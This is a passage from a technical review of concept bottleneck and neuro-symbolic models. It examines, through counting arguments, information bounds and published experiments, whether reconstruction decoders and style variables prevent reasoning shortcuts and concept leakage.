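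They use DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic predictor that adds up the probabilities of all the concept patterns that imply a label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\;c_1 \oplus c_2 \oplus c_3 = y} p(c \mid x)$$

The label loss is lowest when all the probability for each picture goes to patterns of the right parity, and it makes no difference which of the four those are. A deterministic solution assigns one learned pattern to each true pattern, so it has four options for each of the eight. If $S_y$ is the set of patterns with label $y$, the number of solutions is

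$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|} = 4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$$

Only one of these is the intended solution. Another maps every even pattern to 000 and every odd pattern to 001, so its first two variables never change and the third equals the label.

Perfect reconstruction rules that solution out, because a decoder that receives 000 can't tell which of the four even patterns to draw. Two true patterns can no longer share a learned pattern. Within each class, one true pattern then has four options, the next has three, and so on:

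$$\prod_y |S_y|! = 4! \times 4! = 576$$

Reconstruction prevents a model from merging concept patterns but not from swapping them. Suppose the model reads 000 as 011 and 011 as 000, and gets the other six patterns right. Every label is still correct, and the decoder learns to draw 000 when it receives 011. The reconstruction loss doesn't depend on the names of the concepts, so any consistent code reconstructs the input as well as the intended one.

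Concept labels can settle the swaps. If $\nu_y$ of the patterns in class $y$ have concept labels, the number of solutions is $\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|-\nu_y}$ without reconstruction and $\prod_y (|S_y|-\nu_y)!$ with it. For three-bit parity, this gives:

| Patterns per class with concept labels | Without reconstruction | With perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
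| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

With three labelled patterns per class, the model can still identify the fourth pattern as any of the four, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 solutions. Reconstruction makes it use the one remaining learned pattern, which leaves only the intended solution.

Reconstruction therefore reduces the number of labelled patterns needed to guarantee the intended concepts by only one per class, or two of the eight patterns here. Marconato and colleagues point out that the number needed grows in proportion to the number of possible concept combinations, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

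Some of the 576 solutions are fairly harmless because they only reorder the bits or reverse the meaning of some of them, which a person could correct by renaming the variables. There are 24 of these, since the bits have six possible orders and there are four ways to reverse an even number of them. In the other 552, at least one learned variable depends on more than one true bit, so renaming would not help.

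Reducing the number of solutions from 65,536 to 576 also doesn't make the intended one 114 times as likely, because training doesn't choose among them at random. The counts include only deterministic solutions, but any probabilistic mixture of these predicts the labels equally well.

Marconato and colleagues tested what small networks learn in practice when given the three bits directly. The model learned a shortcut when they trained it on labels alone and another when they added reconstruction, even though it reconstructed its input. They show one solution for each objective and don't report how often shortcuts occur. Still, the conditions favoured reconstruction, with no noise, no irrelevant detail and all eight patterns in the training data.

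### Reading each concept separately

The parity counts assume an unrestricted encoder, which can base each learned bit on all three true bits. If each learned bit can depend only on its own true bit, the label loss leaves four solutions: the intended one and three that each reverse two bits. Reconstruction rules out none of these, because all four keep different patterns distinct. If the encoder also uses the same network for every bit, it must reverse all three or none. Reversing all three changes the parity, so only the intended solution remains.

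In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor on three-bit parity and on adding two handwritten digits, with and without encoding each bit or digit separately. The training data included every combination of concepts. Among models that predicted the labels almost perfectly, none with separate encoding had learned shortcuts. Without it, all the parity models and 83% to 100% of the addition models had.

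This removed more shortcuts than reconstruction could and needed no concept labels. But it requires a picture that divides into independent parts, such as two digits side by side. It's much harder to apply to a street scene, where someone first has to find the objects.

### Adding style variables

For details such as the slant and thickness of the handwriting, Marconato and colleagues add style variables $z$, as in GlanceNets. The reconstruction loss becomes

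$$R(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(c,z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid c,z)\big]$$

Their Proposition 6 shows that the earlier conclusion about merging still holds. If $\alpha(g)$ is the learned combination of concepts for the true combination $g$, the deterministic solutions that minimise this loss are exactly those with

$$\alpha(g) \ne \alpha(g') \quad \text{whenever } g \ne g'$$

for all combinations in the training data. With the parity labels, this again leaves 576 solutions.

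The proposition assumes that the concepts $G$ and the style $S$ together determine the picture, and that both can be recovered from it. It also assumes that the encoder and decoder treat concepts and style separately:

$$p(C,Z \mid G,S) = p(C \mid G)\,p(Z \mid S), \qquad p(G,S \mid C,Z) = p(G \mid C)\,p(S \mid Z)$$

Separation is a strong assumption, and the reconstruction loss does not enforce it. If the style variables encode the whole picture, including which digit it shows, the decoder can reconstruct it perfectly without the concept variables. The model can then merge concepts without increasing the reconstruction loss. In the parity example, the count would return to 65,536. Limiting the number of style variables or adding a KL term might discourage this, but neither guarantees separation.

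The assumption also excludes the opposite case, in which the concept variables contain style details, so the proposition can't show whether reconstruction causes this.

### Reconstruction with other mitigations

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. The training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can therefore swap even and odd digits without changing the sums. For example, if it reads a 4 as a 3 and an 8 as a 9, it still gets 12. All the models read each digit separately, but this did not prevent shortcuts with so few pairs.

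Besides DeepProbLog, they used the semantic loss and logic tensor networks, which both penalise a network during training for breaking the rule. They combined reconstruction with concept labels and with an entropy term, which encourages the model to use all the digit values equally often. The figures are F1 scores for the concepts, in percent and averaged over ten runs:

| Mitigation | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
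|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction alone did not lead the models to the intended concepts. Random guessing would score about 10%, so scores near zero mean that the models systematically misread almost every digit. Swapping even and odd digits would produce such scores, and reconstruction can't prevent this swap if each digit still has its own code.

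Reconstruction did help in some combinations. With the semantic loss, adding reconstruction to concept labels raised the score from 21.5% to 61.5%. With DeepProbLog, adding it to entropy and concept labels raised the score from 88.0% to 96.2% and made the results much more consistent between runs. Both gains occurred in models with concept labels, as we would expect from the counting argument. The better alignment of GlanceNets also came from models with concept labels.

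But the pattern isn't consistent. Adding reconstruction to concept labels made no difference to logic tensor networks and almost none to DeepProbLog. Combining it with entropy alone may have harmed logic tensor networks, though those results varied a lot between runs. Reconstruction on its own reduced the label score of logic tensor networks from 98.1% to 76.3%.

Adding a second prediction task worked better on a related problem with only a few pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0% when it learned to predict only the sum, 37.6% when it learned only the product, and 99.8% when it learned both. A second task can distinguish concepts that the original labels leave ambiguous, which a decoder can't do, but someone has to find a suitable task and label the pictures for it.

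### When the model learns its label predictor

An ordinary concept bottleneck model isn't given a rule, so it has to learn its label predictor as well. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) extends the theory to this case. A model meets the paper's standard even if its learned variables are in a different order from the intended concepts, or rename their values, provided the label predictor reverses these changes. A model that predicts the training labels perfectly without meeting this standard has learned a joint reasoning shortcut.

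If concepts and style are separate and every combination of concepts occurs in training, reconstruction again leaves only the one-to-one maps. With $|G|$ possible combinations, there are up to $|G|!$ of them. The labels can't reduce this number if the label predictor is flexible enough. For any one-to-one map $\alpha$ and true rule $\beta^*$, the model can learn the predictor

$$\beta(c) = \beta^*\big(\alpha^{-1}(c)\big)$$

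which first translates the learned concepts back into the true ones. For three bits, $8! = 40{,}320$ maps survive, compared with 576 when the model is given the parity rule. Only 48 of them meet the standard, from six orders of the bits and eight ways to reverse them.

The names can mislead badly under one of the other maps, where the first learned variable is the label $y$ itself and the other two are $g_1$ and $g_2$. A decoder can recover the missing bit as $g_3 = y \oplus g_1 \oplus g_2$, so the reconstruction is perfect. The label predictor only has to copy the first variable, which a linear predictor can do, whereas a linear predictor couldn't compute parity from the intended concepts. A simple label predictor combined with perfect reconstruction can therefore favour the wrong concepts.

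Bortolotti and colleagues also counted shortcuts for MNIST-SumParity, where the label is whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. With only a handful of digits, there are 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule and about 100,000 if it learns the rule. Most of the 100,000 differ from one another only in how the label predictor treats concept values that the encoder never produces. Without these duplicates, about 127 remain, so learning the rule roughly doubles the number of shortcuts.

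They also prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that predicts the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and label predictor. The proof assumes that each picture determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the label predictor gains nothing from dividing probability between concept combinations that imply different labels. Adding two digits has no such shortcuts when the same network reads both digits and all pairs occur in training. On this task, an ordinary bottleneck with no concept labels and no decoder reached a concept F1 of 0.99.

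### Testing reconstruction in concept bottlenecks

On MNIST-SumParity, none of the models learned the intended concepts. The models scored below were trained without concept labels, and the researchers computed the scores after matching each learned value to the digit it fitted best. Collapse is roughly the share of the ten digit values that a model never uses.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
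|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, given the rule | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns the rule as a table | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Self-explaining network, with reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

A collapse of 0.80 means that a model used only two of the ten values. If one value stood for all even digits and the other for all odd digits, the concept F1 would be 0.07, which is what Deep Symbolic Learning scored. It seems to have learned whether a digit is odd or even instead of which digit it is.

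The self-explaining network hardly merged any digits but still got about half of them wrong. This fits the counting argument, but Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low rate of merging to the network's more flexible label predictor, because reconstruction had no benefit when they tested it separately.

In that test, they added reconstruction, an entropy term and contrastive learning to an ordinary bottleneck. Contrastive learning trains a model to give the same concepts to altered copies of a picture and different concepts to different pictures. They also provided concept labels for increasingly many digits, adding two at a time. The labels improved every score. None of the three additions improved the concepts further, even in combination, and only contrastive learning clearly reduced collapse.

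Reconstruction didn't reduce collapse, which is surprising because in theory it should prevent merged concepts. One possible reason is that this model also had style variables, which could have encoded the digit's identity for the decoder. Another is that the reconstruction term had a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for contrastive learning and 1 for entropy, although weights on different losses aren't directly comparable. The researchers also kept only models with the best label scores, and a model can have a perfect label score even if its concepts are merged.

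The result is therefore better evidence about reconstruction as people might use it than about Proposition 6, which assumes perfect reconstruction and separate style variables. It also comes from one dataset. On Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, Bortolotti and colleagues evaluated only contrastive learning.

Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct label predictor either. In another experiment, the training data left out all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. With concept labels for every digit, the bottleneck's label F1 was 0.97 on the kinds of pairs seen in training but only 0.40 on the missing kind. Also training the label predictor on the correct rule raised the F1 on the missing kind to 0.97. A reconstruction term would not teach the label predictor this rule, because it does not train that part of the model.

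### Practical limits

The digit experiments are an easy setting for a decoder, since digits look different from each other and fill most of the picture. Reconstruction works only if the concepts correspond to distinct, separable visual features, according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to reasoning shortcuts by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026). If two concepts look nearly the same, merging them barely changes the reconstruction loss. A decoder also makes the model larger, slower and harder to train.

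Their example of a difficult case is BDD-OIA, a set of pictures of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts. To reconstruct a pedestrian, a model must first separate the person from the background, which may require object outlines or bounding boxes as additional training data. They list no test of reconstruction on this dataset.

Earlier results on BDD-OIA show that a model can predict labels better while predicting concepts worse. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that training DeepProbLog with concept labels raised its concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its label F1 from 71.4% to 68.2%. They did not report results for a model with reconstruction.

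Marconato and colleagues describe contrastive learning as an easier way to discourage merged concepts, though without a formal guarantee. It also requires altered copies of a picture to keep their meaning, and rotating a digit can change it. Another option is to give the model a few labelled examples of each concept and classify new pictures by their similarity to these prototypes. This can remove as many deterministic shortcuts as full concept supervision, but only if the examples of each concept form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation.

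A low reconstruction loss also doesn't rule out a swap, because swapped concepts reconstruct the picture equally well. If there are too few concept labels to check for swaps, one can train several models to high accuracy on the task labels and compare their concepts. Disagreement suggests a shortcut, but the models may also agree because they all learned the same one.

Reconstruction may still make shortcuts easier to repair. If a network reads digits one at a time and keeps all ten distinct, it can only go wrong by giving them the wrong names. Labelled examples of nine digits are then enough to correct all ten names. If the network has merged 3 and 5, however, renaming cannot separate them.

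## Does reconstruction remove extra information or add it?

Even a variable that tracks the concept in its name can carry other information, and a decoder might increase or reduce it.

### What a low reconstruction error guarantees

A decoder can only draw a picture accurately if the code contains information about the picture. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, derive this for concept variables. They train teams of agents to win simulated StarCraft battles. Each agent summarises its history in a set of concept vectors, without concept labels, and a decoder reconstructs the agent's current observation from them. If $q(x \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original input, then

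$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(x \mid z)\big]$$

The inequality holds because no decoder can do better on average than the true distribution of inputs given the code. If the decoder outputs $\hat{x}$ and treats its errors as normally distributed with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\log q(x \mid z) = -\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

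Since $H(X)$ depends only on the data, a lower squared error raises the lower bound on the information in the code. The error can fall without any change to the code if the decoder learns to use it better. But a low enough error guarantees that the code contains the information.

Sun and colleagues conclude that reconstruction promotes faithful concepts. But the bound counts all information about the input, whether or not it belongs to a named concept, so their conclusion covers only half of what faithfulness requires. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) warns that detailed reconstruction may encode fine-grained variation that is useless for later tasks.

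When the decoder receives only the concept variables $Z_C$, the same reasoning gives a minimum amount of leakage. Sun and colleagues don't take this step, but it follows from the definitions. Let $D$ be the decoder's average loss in bits, $-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(x \mid z_C)]$. Then

$$I(X;Z_C \mid C) \ge H(X \mid C) - D$$

The left side is the extra information in the concept variables. $H(X \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the picture that remains once the true concepts are known. It is also the lowest loss a decoder could reach from the true concepts alone. If a decoder reaches a lower loss from the concept variables, they must leak at least the difference between the two losses. This is like surplus accuracy, but for pictures instead of labels.

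For example, suppose a set of pictures varies in only two ways. The bird is striped or not, with equal probability, and the sky has one of four equally likely shades, independent of the stripes. Each picture contains 3 bits, 1 for the stripes and 2 for the sky. A decoder that is given only whether the bird is striped has a loss of at least 2 bits. If a decoder that is given only the model's "striped" variable has a loss of 0.5 bits, that variable must carry at least 1.5 bits about the sky.

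### Where the extra detail goes

Style variables $Z_S$ give the decoder another source of detail. The total information in the code is then

$$I(X;Z_C,Z_S) = I(X;Z_C) + I(X;Z_S \mid Z_C)$$

The reconstruction term rewards the total, however the model divides it. The table applies this to the striped birds, with all figures in bits. The figures are calculated from the definitions, not measured in an experiment.

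| Concept variable stores | Style variable stores | Extra information in concept variable | Information stored twice | Reconstruction loss | Minimum KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stripes and sky | Nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stripes | Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stripes and sky | Sky | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Stripes | Stripes and sky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Without a style variable, the model can lower the reconstruction loss only by storing the sky in the concept variable. This needs eight output levels. If four are near 1 for striped birds and four are near 0 for the others, the concept loss barely rises. In this case, reconstruction therefore adds extra information unless another loss term prevents it.

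The reward for leaking extra information is much smaller if the decoder receives only 0s and 1s. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that concept values sampled from the encoder's probabilities can't determine the whole picture, which hurts reconstruction but also limits leakage. If the encoder outputs 0.9 for one shade of sky and 0.8 for another, a single sampled 0 or 1 gives the decoder only about 0.014 bits of information about the shade. That is of little use to the decoder, although anyone who reads the probability itself can still tell the shades apart.

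A style variable lets the model store the sky outside the concept variables. This should help if leakage happens because the bottleneck is too small to hold everything in the picture, an explanation that Sinha and Zhang attribute to Sawada and Nakamura. But as with GlanceNets, the reconstruction loss is the same whichever variable stores the sky.

The KL term doesn't determine which variable stores a fact either. With a standard normal prior and independent noise in each variable, each variable's average KL penalty is at least the information it holds about the picture. Storing a fact in two variables therefore doubles the minimum penalty, which discourages copies. But the minimum is 3 bits whether the sky is stored only in the concept variable or only in the style variable.

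A large enough weight $\beta$ on the KL term can stop the model from storing the sky at all, but $\beta$ may have to be enormous. Many decoders, including the one that Sun and colleagues assume, predict each part of the input separately given the code. If the sky covers 1,000 pixels and the code omits its shade, the reconstruction loss can rise by 2 bits per pixel, or 2,000 bits in total. Storing the shade once adds only about $2\beta$ bits to the weighted KL term, so the penalty wouldn't outweigh the saving until $\beta$ reached about 1,000. Marconato and colleagues found that GlanceNets aligned best with $\beta$ around 1. The comparison depends on how the paper scaled its other losses, but a weight like that probably keeps out only details that barely improve reconstruction.

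Besides reconstructing each agent's observation, Sun and colleagues' model compresses all the agents' concepts $C$ into a vector $Z$ and reconstructs the state of the whole battle from it. The KL term limits the information that passes from $C$ to $Z$, just as it limits what an ordinary variational autoencoder stores about a picture. They say that it also encourages the concepts themselves to keep only compressible information, but their own argument shows that the concepts contain at least as much information about the battle as $Z$ does, so limiting $Z$ does not limit the concepts.

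The minimality penalty from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* does depend on whether the model stores the sky in a concept variable or in the style variable. It penalizes a concept variable for information beyond its own concept, so storing the sky there adds at least 2 bits to the penalty, while storing it in the style variable adds nothing. With a style variable, the model can therefore satisfy both objectives by reconstructing the picture without any leakage. Without one, the reconstruction term favors storing the sky in the concept variable and the penalty discourages it, so their weights determine how much of the sky that variable stores.

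Of these terms, only the KL term discourages the style variable from also storing the stripes. *ConceptVAE* (2025), a model for heart ultrasound images, addresses an extreme version of this problem, in which the style variables represent everything and the concepts lose their meaning. It adds a second reconstruction from the concepts alone, with a blurred version of the image as the target. Because the target is blurred, storing fine texture in the concepts no longer reduces the reconstruction error, but storing something as large as the colour of a sky still could.

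### Leakage as a change in the data

Marconato and colleagues approached leakage differently when they designed GlanceNets, treating it as a form of domain shift, meaning that the test pictures come from a different distribution than the training pictures. In their account, leakage occurs when a factor that was fixed during training, like the snow in the earlier example, varies at test time and is statistically dependent on the factors that varied during training.

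More concept labels may not reduce leakage. If "is a four" and "is a five" are related to the shapes of other digits, a variable that tracks fours more accurately may also reveal more about those digits. A model trained only on fours and fives can't learn to ignore a difference between threes and eights.

Their remedy is open-set rejection, which refuses to predict on pictures that look unlike the training data. A GlanceNet makes two checks:

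- The picture's code must lie within a certain distance of a class prototype. Each class has its own distance threshold, chosen so that 95% of its training examples pass.
- The squared difference between the picture and its reconstruction must be below a threshold that 95% of the training examples meet.

A picture has to pass both checks. At least 90% of the training pictures do, so the method can also reject up to 10% of familiar pictures.

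### The digit and dSprites tests

The first test adapts the odd-even digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. The encoder trained only on fours and fives, with a concept label for every picture. The GlanceNet had two variables for the concepts and eight only for reconstruction, while the ordinary bottleneck had just the two concept variables. Marconato and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on the two concept variables to predict whether the other digits were odd or even.

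The second test used dSprites, the dataset of white shapes on a black background. During training, shape, size and rotation varied, but every object stayed near the centre. The models were then tested on telling objects in one corner from objects in the opposite corner. Both models had five variables, three for shape and one each for size and rotation, so the GlanceNet had no style variables here.

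Half the answers should be right by chance in both tasks. The leakage score is therefore

$$\text{leakage} = 2\,\big|\text{acc} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. To find out what rejection contributed, they also tested a GlanceNet without it:

| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | about 28% | 80% |
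| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet with rejection | about 2% | near 0% |

On the digits, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 64%, 65% and 51%. On dSprites, the ordinary bottleneck was about 90% accurate and the GlanceNet without rejection about 99%.

Of these tests, the comparison between the ordinary bottleneck and the GlanceNet without rejection comes closest to testing the decoder's effect, and it gives no sign that a decoder reduces leakage. The two-point difference on the digits is too small to mean much. On dSprites, the model with the decoder leaked clearly more. That model also had no style variables, which is when one would expect reconstruction to do the most harm.

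However, this doesn't show that the decoder caused the difference. The GlanceNet also had a random code, a KL term and class prototypes. Because the objects barely moved during training, information about their position would hardly have improved reconstruction. The encoder may have responded to off-centre objects in an arbitrary way that happened to reveal where they were. On the digits, a simpler variational autoencoder with a standard normal prior leaked about as much as the GlanceNet without rejection, so the class prototypes don't seem to have made much difference there.

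The dSprites result is also hard to reconcile with part of the domain-shift account. Position is independent of shape, size and rotation in this dataset, yet leakage was much higher than on the digits, so leakage can't require statistical dependence between the fixed and varying factors. The result is still consistent with the account's claim that training can't teach a model to ignore a factor that never varied.

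### What rejection does to the score

Marconato and colleagues implement rejection in these tests by giving each rejected picture a random label. This lowers the leakage score without changing the concept variables. If the model rejects a share $r$ of the test pictures and accuracy on the rest is $a$, overall accuracy is $r/2 + (1-r)a$, so

$$\text{leakage} = (1-r)\cdot 2\,\big|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

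On the digits, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test pictures. If the remaining 15% were as easy to classify as the rest, giving the rejected pictures random labels would by itself reduce the score from 30% to 4.5%. The reported score is about 2%, not far below that. Anyone who reads the two concept variables directly can still predict whether a digit is odd or even about as well as before.

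The same is true on dSprites, where Marconato and colleagues say that the codes for the two corners are well separated and that this implies substantial leakage. The score is close to zero because the model rejects almost all the pictures.

Rejection is still useful, because a user who gets no prediction won't be misled by a concept value that depends on something absent from the model's training data. Here, reconstruction error flags unfamiliar inputs at test time. On dSprites, it accounted for nearly all the rejections, because the decoder had only learned to draw objects at the centre and reconstructed the off-centre ones badly.

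The alarm only works if the decoder reconstructs unfamiliar pictures poorly. A more capable decoder might reconstruct an off-centre object well enough to pass the check. The alarm could also miss a small change, such as an unfamiliar foot on a robot, which may add little to the error over the whole picture. Rejecting unfamiliar pictures also doesn't reduce leakage on familiar ones. The four-value code (0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1) arises on ordinary training data, so most pictures that carry it would pass both checks.

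### Whether spare variables help

Marconato and colleagues tested the style variables more directly in another experiment on CelebA. Besides the ten-variable GlanceNet, they trained versions with 20 and 40 variables, and measured alignment only on the ten labelled ones. Alignment improved with 20 variables and was particularly high with 40.

This is what one would expect if spare variables relieve the named concepts of unrelated detail. The 20-variable version is the cleaner test, because the 40-variable one also had a penalty on total correlation:

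$$(\beta - 1)\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q(z_i)\Big)$$

Total correlation is zero when all the variables are independent, so this penalty discourages the model from storing a fact twice. In the example with the striped birds, total correlation would be 2 bits if both variables stored the sky. It would be zero if only the concept variable did, so the penalty can't move misplaced information to the right variable.

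The result is encouraging for style variables, but the alignment score still does not measure unlabelled detail such as lighting, the kind of extra information a decoder is most likely to add.

### Separating known from unknown concepts

Generative models need extra variables even more than classifiers do, because a handful of named attributes can't specify a whole face. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024), Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues put a layer of concept embeddings inside three kinds of image generator. Each named concept has a vector, as in a concept embedding model, and one more vector represents everything the named concepts don't cover. The rest of the network generates the image from all these vectors. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a variant that takes less compute because it inserts a concept autoencoder into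 a generator that is already trained.

If the unknown vector repeats the named concepts, changing a concept may have no effect on the picture. This is the generative version of concept-residual leakage. Ismail and colleagues try to prevent it with an orthogonality loss. For $k$ named vectors $w_i$ and an unknown vector $w_{k+1}$, the loss for one picture is

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\frac{w_i \cdot w_{k+1}}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_{k+1} \rVert}\right|$$

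The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss is zero when they are at right angles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the loss as intended to make the unknown part carry information distinct from the named concepts.

Two vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose $a$ is 1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other, the named vector is $(a, 0)$, and the unknown vector is $(0, a)$. The vectors are always at right angles, but each reveals whether the person is smiling. The loss also doesn't penalize unrelated detail in a named vector if the unknown vector doesn't point in a similar direction.

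To test the parts of their design, Ismail and colleagues generated pictures that lacked a concept, switched the concept on, and used a separate classifier to check whether it appeared. They call the success rate steerability:

| Version of the generator | Steerability |
|---|---|
| Complete | 25.6% |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 19.9% |
| Without the unknown vector | 16.5% |
| Without the concept loss | 11.0% |

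Removing the unknown vector also made the pictures much worse. Their FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, rose to 44.1, while comparable models scored about 9. The named vectors evidently didn't capture everything the unknown vector had provided. The drop in steerability might mean they captured some of it, but the classifier may also have been less accurate on the poor pictures.

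This experiment is weak evidence about reconstruction. It used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and the loss Ismail and colleagues give for it has no reconstruction term. They also didn't measure leakage in the named vectors. They list concept leakage as a limitation of their model and suggest that the alignment methods of Marconato, Passerini and Teso could address it.

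### Dependence that a linear penalty misses

Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, study a model that reconstructs its input, a variational autoencoder for gene activity in single cells. It has named concepts for cell type and tissue, and 128 unknown variables for everything else, including which donor a cell came from. To predict how a donor's cells would look in another tissue, the model encodes a cell, changes the tissue concept, and decodes the result with the same unknown variables.

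The original version of this model penalises covariance between the named and unknown variables, which detects only linear relationships. To test whether this penalty is enough, the group simulated 240,000 cells from 150 donors and withheld 20 donors from training. In one dataset, gene activity differed in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, by the same amount for every donor. In the other, 150 genes instead had a donor-specific pattern that was three times as strong in the ileum. These patterns averaged zero across donors, so tissue had no covariance with the genes, although the variance of the pattern was nine times as large in the ileum.

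They compared the covariance penalty with one based on the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). For every pair of cells in a batch, nHSIC calculates how similar their named concepts are and how similar their unknown variables are. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables of similarities and $H$ is the matrix that centres them, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{nHSIC}} = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\,\text{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

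It is high when cells with similar concepts also have similar unknown variables, and it can detect nonlinear relationships.

The score below divides the distance between the edited cells and the donor's real ileum cells by the distance between those real cells and the average training population in the ileum. Lower is better, and a score below 1 means that the edit captured something specific to the donor. The figures are medians over the withheld donors, for three penalty weights:

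| Effect of tissue | Penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all donors | Covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Same for all donors | nHSIC | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Same for all donors | Both | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.02 |
| Amplifies donor's pattern | Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Amplifies donor's pattern | nHSIC | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Amplifies donor's pattern | Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

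The covariance penalty alone failed at every weight when the effect was nonlinear, but the two penalties together worked well unless they were too strong. On real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the score was 0.96 with only the covariance penalty at weight 10 and 0.41 with both penalties at that weight. Traeuble and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

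These results show that adding a decoder and variables for unknown factors doesn't separate the two kinds of information well enough by itself, and that a weak penalty can miss the problem. They don't show how much extra information the named variables contained. Even perfect independence between the named and unknown variables wouldn't rule out leakage. If the "striped" variable stores the sky and the style variable stores nothing, the two are independent, but the "striped" variable still has 2 bits of extra information.

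The way the group trains the decoder may even encourage this. The decoder receives the predicted concept probabilities instead of the true values, so small differences between those probabilities could help it reconstruct the cell. Giving it the true 0s and 1s would prevent such differences from improving reconstruction during training, but every training example would then need concept labels.

### The missing ablation

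A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that removed a reconstruction term and measured the effect on leakage using CTL, ICL, OIS, NIS or $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$. Moreau and colleagues measured CTL and ICL with and without a leakage penalty, and Galliamov and colleagues measured OIS and NIS with and without an information bottleneck, but neither group tested a decoder.

Sun and colleagues removed the decoder that reconstructs each agent's observation. On one difficult StarCraft map, this reduced the agents' success more than removing either of the other two components tested, but on another it made little difference. The researchers suggest that reconstruction keeps the meaning of the concepts stable across different types of unit. That may be true, but success in battle can't show it, because extra information in the concepts could also help the agents win.

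To examine what the concepts mean, they also measured how strongly each one affects the decoder's reconstruction of each part of the observation. Different concepts mostly affected different parts, such as particular allies or enemies. This is some evidence that the concepts are organised sensibly, but the measurement shows only how the decoder uses them. Without concept labels, it also can't show how much information a concept carries beyond an intended meaning.

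Running the missing experiment with the usual scores might not settle the question. In the example with the striped birds, suppose the sky is unrelated to the label and to every other concept. A "striped" variable that stores the sky then has 2 bits of extra information, but all five scores show no leakage, because they measure only information about the label or other concepts. ICL would rise if a second concept variable also stored the sky.

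The withheld-information score from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* would be a better measure. Datasets such as MPI3D label each picture with every factor that varies, so researchers could withhold background colour or camera height and compare otherwise identical models with and without a decoder, and with and without style variables.
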